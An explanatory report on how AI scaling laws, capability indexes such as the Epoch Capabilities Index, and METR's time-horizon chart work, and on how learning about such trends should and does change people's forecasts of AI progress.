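# How learning about AI scaling trends changes people's forecasts of AI progress

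## Scaling trends and what it means to change a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved fairly steadily as developers have trained larger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers chart these trends, and people who want to know where AI is heading often start from the charts. Someone who learns how steady the improvement has been might bring forward their *AI timeline*, meaning their forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. They might also push it back or leave it unchanged.

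How a scaling trend changes a reader's forecast depends on what the reader already knew or expected. A researcher who has followed the trend for years has already built it into their forecast and has little to learn from seeing it again. A reader who assumed that progress was slow may learn a great deal. Someone whom excited press coverage had led to expect even faster growth could see the same chart and slow their forecast down. Even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

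Direct evidence is limited, and no published randomised experiment appears to have shown people an AI scaling graph and then measured their forecasts of AI progress. Indirect evidence includes experiments on related questions and records of forecasters who knew the trends. Interpreting this evidence requires knowing what the trends are and how much a sensible person should change their forecast after seeing them.

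### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power ("compute") used to train it. For a language model, the usual measure of error is the *loss*. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, across tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero.

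*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a basic scaling law with that floor built in. In symbols:

L(X) = L∞ + k · X^(−α)

Here X is model size, data or compute; L∞ is the floor; k is a fitted constant; and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls.

The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly with each factor as long as the others did not hold it back. For compute, with a well-chosen model size and enough data, they fitted a formula without a floor:

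L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

The constant C₀ cancels out in any comparison between two compute budgets. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. An 11% cut, for example from 3.0 to 2.67 (in natural-log units), raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right next token from about 5% to about 7%.

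The same formula shows both great regularity and steeply diminishing returns, so two readers could easily come away with opposite impressions.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that as compute grows, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of the increase into model size. To test the new finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

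People can know a scaling law without knowing how long it will hold. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that the trends must level off eventually. They estimated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day), give or take a factor of ten. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, Gopher's training budget was about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, by the figure Hoffmann and colleagues give. The predicted contradiction assumed that training data would grow slowly with compute, and the Chinchilla work changed that part of the recipe. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the Chinchilla fit's estimates and confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats any such law as a local empirical model, which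 seems right, since people who accept all the same data can still disagree about the next result.

### From loss to tasks, and from tasks to dates

Forecasters mostly care about what AI will be able to do, which cannot be predicted from loss alone. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any given task. A small fall in the average could come from a slight improvement on all tokens or a large improvement on a few.

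Gradual improvement can also produce sudden gains on some tasks. If a problem requires ten correct steps in a row, and the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it will solve about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Kaplan and colleagues warned more generally that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

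Later work found that the link between loss and task scores is inconsistent. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that performance follows a predictable curve on some tasks as models scale up, but on others it gets worse, changes direction, fluctuates or shows no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites their finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss does correspond to capability, even across different model designs, as long as the training data stay fixed. Developers rarely keep their data fixed between releases, so this result is of limited use for comparing commercial models.

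A *capability trend* is the pattern of AI performance across model release dates. Performance might be measured by scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) or by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. A scaling law doesn't include dates, whereas a capability trend combines the effects of everything that changed between releases, including budgets, chip prices, algorithms and post-training. Post-training is the further training that developers do after the main run, for instance to make a model follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that it can shift task performance substantially while the compute of the main run stays the same. A capability trend could therefore continue after gains from scale had slowed. It could also stall while the scaling law still held,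 if nobody paid for the next tenfold increase in compute.

Forecasters have to add several assumptions to get from loss to a date, as the research institute Epoch did in its Direct Approach model. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the model's steps. Epoch starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumes that an AI is as good at science as a human scientist if nobody can tell their scientific writing apart. It then chooses how long a text the AI must be able to write without being distinguishable, and guesses how much slower human judges are than ideal ones at spotting the difference. This gives an upper bound on the compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch converts that compute into a year using projections of algorithms, spending and hardware prices. With Epoch's inputs, the model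 gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. Convergence Analysis varied the two judgement-based inputs, the text length and the slowness of human judges, and found the output fairly sensitive to both.

This matters when testing whether learning about scaling changes forecasts. A person can read a scaling law, believe it completely and still keep the same timeline, because their doubts were about one of the other steps.

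### Linear and logarithmic axes

Most charts of AI progress have at least one logarithmic axis. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on a linear axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, as plotted on two charts, each 10 centimetres tall.

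| Year | Value | Height on linear chart | Height on logarithmic chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 cm | 4 cm |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 cm | 6 cm |
| 8 | 256 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear chart, the curve looks almost flat for six years, then climbs three quarters of its height in the last two. The logarithmic chart shows a straight line that rises one centimetre a year. To estimate the value in year 12, a reader can extend that line with a ruler to 12 centimetres, which represents 4,096. On the linear chart, the same point would be 40 centimetres up, off the page. People who extend such curves by eye tend to guess too low, an error called exponential growth bias.

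Logarithmic charts can mislead too. A forecast error of one centimetre on the chart looks trivial but can mean the forecast was off by a factor of two. Readers are also tempted to extend a straight line, whether or not there is a reason for the trend to continue.

Two kinds of straight line are easy to confuse. Exponential growth over time looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and ordinary dates along the bottom. A power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues found between compute and loss, looks straight when both axes are logarithmic, and it slopes gently down because loss falls as compute increases. Extending the exponential trend gives a forecast for future years, while extending the power law predicts how far loss would fall with more compute, but not when that compute will be used.

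### How far a forecast should move

An *update* is a change in a forecast after new information. Probability theory gives a standard for how large it should be, and an invented example shows how to apply that standard.

Suppose someone gives 70% to the statement "the trend continues" and 30% to "the trend stalls". A developer is about to release a new model. If the trend continues, this person thinks, there is a 0.8 chance that the model's score lands close to the trend line (an *on-trend result*). If the trend has stalled, the chance is only 0.2. The overall chance of an on-trend result is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The model comes out and its score is on trend. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

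0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

The person should move from 70% to about 90%. A second person who sees the same result and agrees on the 0.8 and the 0.2, but started at 95%, should move to 0.76 / 0.77, or about 99%. Both updates are correct, though the first is 20 points and the second only 4. So if people's average forecast barely changes after they see a trend in a survey, that alone doesn't show they ignored it.

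The update is large because 0.8 is much higher than 0.2, and people can reasonably disagree about how far apart the two figures should be. Someone who expects a stall, but not for another five years, would give an on-trend result next month almost the same chance under either statement. If the second figure is 0.7 instead of 0.2, belief rises only from 70% to about 73%. A reader who has already seen every point on a chart learns nothing new from looking at it again, however strong their belief.

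A timeline forecast also depends on how likely a milestone is if the trend continues and if it stalls. Suppose the first person gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if the trend continues and a 10% chance if it stalls. The result should then raise their forecast for the milestone from 45% to about 55%, so a 20-point change in their belief about the trend becomes a 10-point change in the forecast. For the person who began 95% confident that the trend would continue, the same estimates give a rise from 57.5% to about 59%, which would be hard to detect in a survey.

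The result might also have been bad. A score well off the trend, which had a chance of 0.38, would have taken the first person from 70% down to about 37%. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the belief that this person should expect to hold afterwards:

0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.368 = 0.70

The likely small rise and the less likely large fall cancel exactly, so the forecaster's expected update before seeing the result is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky derives this as a general law of probability in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Statisticians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale, and *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) traces the idea back through de Finetti and Doob, who likened learning to a fair game against nature. So anyone who feels sure that next year's models will shorten their timeline should shorten it today.

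A careful forecaster can revise in the same direction year after year. *What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the true value of a quantity differs from a forecaster's starting guess, the forecasts should move fairly steadily towards it as data come in. The forecaster cannot predict the direction of this movement in advance. The first person in the example does not know whether the trend will continue, and expects no change on average, but an observer who somehow knew that it would continue could predict an average rise from 70% to about 80%. A run of shortening timelines could therefore come from a careful forecaster whose starting guess was off or from one who reacted too little each time, and the direction of the revisions alone is not enough to tell which.

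*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty shrinks. Someone who swings widely between short and long timelines for years, and ends up no surer than before, is probably overreacting.

### How an information experiment works

These calculations set a standard for how people should update. To learn how people actually update, researchers run *information experiments*, in which they give randomly chosen people a piece of information and compare their later beliefs with those of people who did not get it. Researchers choose people at random because those who seek out AI charts on their own probably differ in many other ways from those who don't.

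*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how economists run such studies. Typically the researchers ask everyone for their current belief, show the information to the treatment group, then ask again. The first question lets them separate people who started too high from people who started too low. In a study by Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz, people learned where they stood in the income distribution. Accurate information moved these two groups in opposite directions, so an average over everyone would have hidden much of the change. A chart of AI trends could easily move enthusiasts and sceptics in opposite directions too.

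The comparison group may get no information, or different information on the same subject. If it gets different information, everyone has spent time thinking about the topic, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from the content. A comparison group that gets nothing suits the simpler question of what effect seeing the chart has compared with seeing no chart.

Researchers often express the result as a *learning rate*, the share of the gap between a person's first belief and the new information that the person closes, after subtracting any change in the comparison group. Suppose a respondent guesses that a benchmark score rose by 10 points last year, and the chart shows a rise of 30. If the respondent then answers 16, and people who saw no chart don't change their guesses, the learning rate is 6/20, or 0.3. Under standard assumptions, the rate is the weight a person puts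 on the new information relative to their first belief, so a rate below 1 is not a sign of stubbornness. In the economic studies that Haaland and colleagues collect, rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are common, though some are as high as 0.8.

People's beliefs about a fact change more easily than the attitudes that seem to depend on it. In one experiment in the review, by Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso, information about social mobility raised people's estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points, but their policy preferences hardly changed on average. A study of AI trends would need to measure forecasts of future AI as well as knowledge of past scores, because people could answer correctly about the chart without changing their timelines.

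Participants may guess what answer the researcher wants and give it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who has just seen a steeply rising line and is then asked how soon AI will match humans can easily work out which answer the researcher seems to want. To measure how large the effect can get, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, gave participants hints about the researchers' aims in 11 classic tasks. The resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is modest. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, argue from studies with over 12,000 participants that online surveys are fairly robust to the problem, and de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design normally addresses it. None of these tests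 concerned AI charts, though, and when the true update should be only a point or two, even a modest distortion could outweigh it.

The other problem is that effects fade. In a study of recession forecasts that Haaland and colleagues describe, the learning rate fell from 0.32 straight after people saw the information to 0.13 two weeks later. Forgetting can be much faster. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, asked 984 people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a made-up product was positive. Each person saw three products, and got a statistic about the reviews of one, the story of a single review for another and no information about the third. At first, the statistic moved beliefs by about 20 percentage points and the story by about 18. A day later, the statistic's effect was about 5 points and the story's about 12. A scaling chart is a statistic,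 and a striking demonstration of what one AI system can do is closer to a story, so the chart's effect may well fade sooner.

Researchers measure fading by surveying the same people again, usually one to eight weeks later. Some disguise the second survey as an unrelated study, with a different consent form and questions on other subjects. The disguise also guards against the first problem, because people who do not connect the two surveys have no reason to give the answer they think the first study's researchers wanted.

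## Comparing successive models side by side

Researchers and commentators have shown AI progress by comparing older models with newer ones, using loss curves, sample outputs, school-age equivalents, human scores and composite indexes. The same two models can look almost identical in one comparison and far apart in another, so the choice of comparison could affect what people expect next.

### Loss curves and sample outputs

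Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against the amount of text processed in training, with one curve for each model size. The curves for larger models fall faster and end lower. A viewer can see that a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, and can guess roughly where the curve for a model ten times the size would lie. But like the scaling law itself, the chart doesn't show when such a model will be built or what it will be able to do.

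Sample outputs are much easier to grasp. In 2022 Google researchers trained an image generator called Parti at four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and gave all four the same prompts. One prompt was for a photo of a kangaroo in an orange hoodie and blue sunglasses, in front of the Sydney Opera House, holding a sign that reads "Welcome Friends!" The smaller models garbled the lettering, and the largest spelled it correctly.

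Because the four models shared a design, the pictures isolate the effect of size unusually well. But a viewer might misjudge the increases in size, which look equal in a row of evenly spaced pictures. The second model is about twice the size of the first, the third is four times the size of the second, and the fourth is nearly seven times the size of the third. The viewer also can't tell how much larger a fifth model would have to be to produce another visible improvement.

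Comparisons of text are harder to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI published a page showing how models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 answer the same 14 prompts, and readers argued about it on the forum Hacker News in a thread called *OpenAI Progress*. One reader thought text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, wrote a much better 50-word story about a sentient toaster than GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. Another preferred GPT-5's story.

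A model usually gives a different answer each time it runs, so one answer per model is a very small sample. The choice of prompt matters even more, because it can make the same progress look large or small. An old model can write a passable 50-word story, which leaves little room for a newer one to look better, but it might get nowhere on a hard mathematics problem, where a newer model's improvement could look much larger.

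### School ages and human scores

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He linked this progression to growth in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. He argued that if effective compute kept growing at the same rate, the four years after GPT-4 would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought it plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

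The ladder of school stages leads to a definite forecast because people know from children's schooling what comes after high school. But the data on the first three models do not show that the next stage for AI is a graduate or a researcher. The steps were also uneven, with the first taking about 15 months and the second almost three years. And models do not acquire abilities in the order that children do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image, which many preschoolers can do.

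Other charts compare AI with people directly. A well-known one from Our World in Data uses figures compiled by Douwe Kiela and colleagues. It has a line for each of several benchmarks, in areas such as handwriting recognition and reading comprehension, with the first AI score set at −100 and the human score at zero. The lines rise past zero one after another, and the newer ones are generally steeper. Kiela and colleagues noted in 2021 that AI took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tests.

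The steepness of each line depends partly on the first AI system's score on that benchmark. Suppose people score 90% on two benchmarks, and the first AI system scores 50% on one and 80% on the other. A gain of 20 percentage points on the first, or 5 on the second, moves the line halfway to human level. If designers build new benchmarks that are only slightly too hard for current AI systems, the lines will get steeper even if AI improves at a constant rate.

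When a line crosses zero, viewers may conclude that AI has overtaken people at reading, for example, when it has done so only on one reading test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in practice. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier AI could do, rather than on human performance. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues gave models the regular work of their research institute, such as graphic design and project planning, and held them to the standards they expect of staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the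 standard expected of staff.

It is also unclear where to mark human performance on a chart. Most people get nearly everything right on benchmarks of visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. A chart of only one kind of benchmark would therefore mislead readers about how models compare with people in general.

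### Composite scales

According to Epoch AI, within one to three years benchmarks tend to become useless for comparing the best models, because the top scores bunch up near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the technique to educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The ECI can likewise compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both.

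Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all three quantities at once, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no data on dates or compute in the fit, yet the best models' estimated capability rose roughly in a straight line over time.

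The formula also shows why a single benchmark can mislead. The table shows how the same ten-point gain in capability would look on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

| Older model's capability | Newer model's capability | Older model's score | Newer model's score | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 | 135 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 |
| 145 | 155 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
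| 165 | 175 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4 |

Someone who saw only the first or last pair of scores might think progress had stalled, while the middle pair looks like a breakthrough.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI at release, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This was the highest score as of early November 2026. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, because Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Fable 5.2 is therefore about as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above the original GPT-4, which scored 126, but the later gain took 15 months and the earlier one took 29.

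A single overall score can hide differences between domains. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, below the older Fable 5.1's 167. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that the big AI companies report with ones that they don't. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, and the difference could have been due to chance. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on the same scale.

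A chart of a composite index over time makes it easy to extend the trend with a straight line. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Adding 15 months of growth at that rate to GPT-5's score gives a forecast of about 168 for November 2026, which Fable 5.2 exceeded. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend at the start of September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In both cases, a straight line would have led viewers to expect too little progress, although people often worry that it will lead them to expect too much.

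### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it less of an advance than GPT-4 had been. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article about the launch, described an industry-wide shift from large advances to incremental gains. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model failed to beat a rival on one test of abstract reasoning and only matched the trend on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

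By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimate a larger jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On their original scale, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.61, which makes the second jump roughly 60% larger (about 1.0 units, compared with 0.6). They suggest two possible reasons for the mismatch. OpenAI released many more notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The estimates for early models are also especially unreliable, because few of the benchmarks cover them.

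Another reason to doubt the 0.6 is that the calculation uses text-davinci-001 as "GPT-3" instead of the original 2020 model. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 further to follow instructions. If the original was weaker, the first jump was larger than estimated.

By another measure, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI compared the models' time horizons, as estimated by the evaluation organisation METR, and found that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's (about 5.2 doublings), while GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's (about 4.6 doublings). So it isn't clear which jump was larger, but neither measure supports the idea that progress slowed drastically after GPT-4.

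The explanation based on intermediate releases looks plausible given the ECI data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, nine other models set a new record on the index, six of them from OpenAI. GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points, from 147.5. The index can't measure such a small gain well, because the 90% interval for the previous record holder, o3-pro, runs from about 146 to 151 and includes GPT-5's score. Someone who used every new model as it came out would have experienced most of the 24-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 before GPT-5 was released.

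Many people came to GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023 scores 113, so these users saw a single jump of about 13 points. In the Hacker News thread, one reader recalled the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as huge compared with recent steps, but thought GPT-3.5 itself had been the first real shock.

By the same reasoning, someone who had used only GPT-4o before August 2025 could have gained about 20 points by switching to GPT-5. Wildeford called the model "a giant leap for normal people" in the subtitle of the article. But the launch went badly for many ordinary users. OpenAI had built a router to choose which version of GPT-5 answered each question, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it failed immediately. OpenAI then gave paying users the older models back.

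Expectations probably played a part too. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the story of AI hitting a wall was wrong, and that expectations had shaped how people saw the facts. OpenAI had used a whole new number for GPT-3 and for GPT-4, and people had waited more than two years for GPT-5.

A forecaster who had already updated on o1 and o3 could reasonably have a muted reaction to GPT-5, because it was slightly better than o3 and taught them little new. But they would be wrong to treat their mild surprise as evidence of little progress since GPT-4 and lengthen their timeline because of it.

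Frequent releases may make progress less visible, but this is still a guess. GPT-5 had a bad launch, faced high expectations and had a smaller lead over the previous model, so we can't tell from the reaction how much each factor contributed. Researchers could test the effect of frequent releases by showing one group answers from only GPT-4 and GPT-5, showing another group answers from the models in between as well, and asking both groups how much AI had improved.

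Progress can also be harder to notice because everyday tasks no longer test the best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found that the model with the record score would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Its advantage was on difficult, complex or long tasks. People who rarely give AI such tasks could conclude from experience that it had stopped improving.

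### The dispute over sudden jumps

Arithmetic became a standard example of an ability that seems to arrive suddenly. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many such cases. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

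Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so steady improvement can look sudden, as it does on problems with many steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

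However, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, performance stays at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a threshold. Gradual improvement can also produce a real jump in usefulness, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the right total.

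Forecasters can anticipate a jump in scores if partial credit shows that the smaller models are improving steadily. Without such a measure, comparing two models can lead them to underestimate or overestimate the next gain. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models both scored near zero on three-digit addition, so a forecaster comparing them might have concluded that scale did not help. If the forecaster had then compared the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions, the gain of more than 70 points might have suggested that another gain that large would follow, although a model that already scores 80% can gain at most 20 more points.

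### Measuring progress in working time

Ali Merali of Yale University has tried to express scaling in units that matter outside AI research. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks, such as revising a financial report or assessing a supplier's contract, and randomly assigned each person either an AI model, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if expert graders gave the result at least 5 out of 7.

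Each year of progress in the best models cut the time people needed by about 8%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with today's model would take about 40 minutes with one released five years later. Merali estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute alone cuts the time by 5.9%. Compute grew about sixfold a year in the period covered, which would cut the time by about 4.6% a year, so extra compute accounts for a little over half of the yearly gain and better algorithms for the rest.

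When the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People without AI averaged 3.5, while people with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. People with AI improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse, so their finished reports showed no progress between Llama 2 and GPT-5.

The tasks took only about half an hour on average, and people used the models through a chat window, without tools. The saving could be quite different for models that work for hours on their own.

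Merali also used the results to revise an economic forecast. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.5% over a decade, assuming AI stayed as capable as it was in early studies of ChatGPT. Merali kept his framework but used the new experiment's estimates and assumed the benefit would grow by 8% a year, which raised the result to about 20%. Some of that increase comes from the new estimates of AI's present benefit rather than the assumed growth, but the calculation still shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the forecaster assumes AI will improve.

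As with scaling graphs, no published study appears to have tested whether sample outputs, school ages, human-level charts or composite indexes change people's forecasts of AI. Merali's experiment assigned models to participants at random, as such a test would need to, but it measured their work, not their expectations. Asking participants at the end when AI will be able to do their whole job would have shown whether using a stronger model for an hour or two shortens people's timelines.

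## The METR time-horizon chart

Time horizons use a more familiar unit than ECI scores. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then uses those times to estimate how long a task each AI model can complete. When these estimates are plotted on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates, they lie close to a straight line. The chart is one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress, but people disagree about how much it should change a forecast.

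### How METR makes the chart

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster. A computer scores every attempt.

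The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

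Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task gave a graded score, they set the pass mark at human performance. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to that decline. With logarithms to base 2, it is:

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. The fitted parameters are β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly 50%.

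The table shows the curve for an invented model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

This model would sometimes complete a task much longer than its horizon and sometimes fail a much shorter one. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 12 minutes.

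Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

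### The doubling time since 2025

METR published its first results in March 2025. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and horizons had doubled about every seven months in between. A later version added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Because o3 lay well above the long-run trend line, Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up since 2024.

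In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time had been 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The difference came mostly from the change in tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

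The larger set soon became too easy for the best models as well. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update includes longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers.

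METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, and they did worse. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

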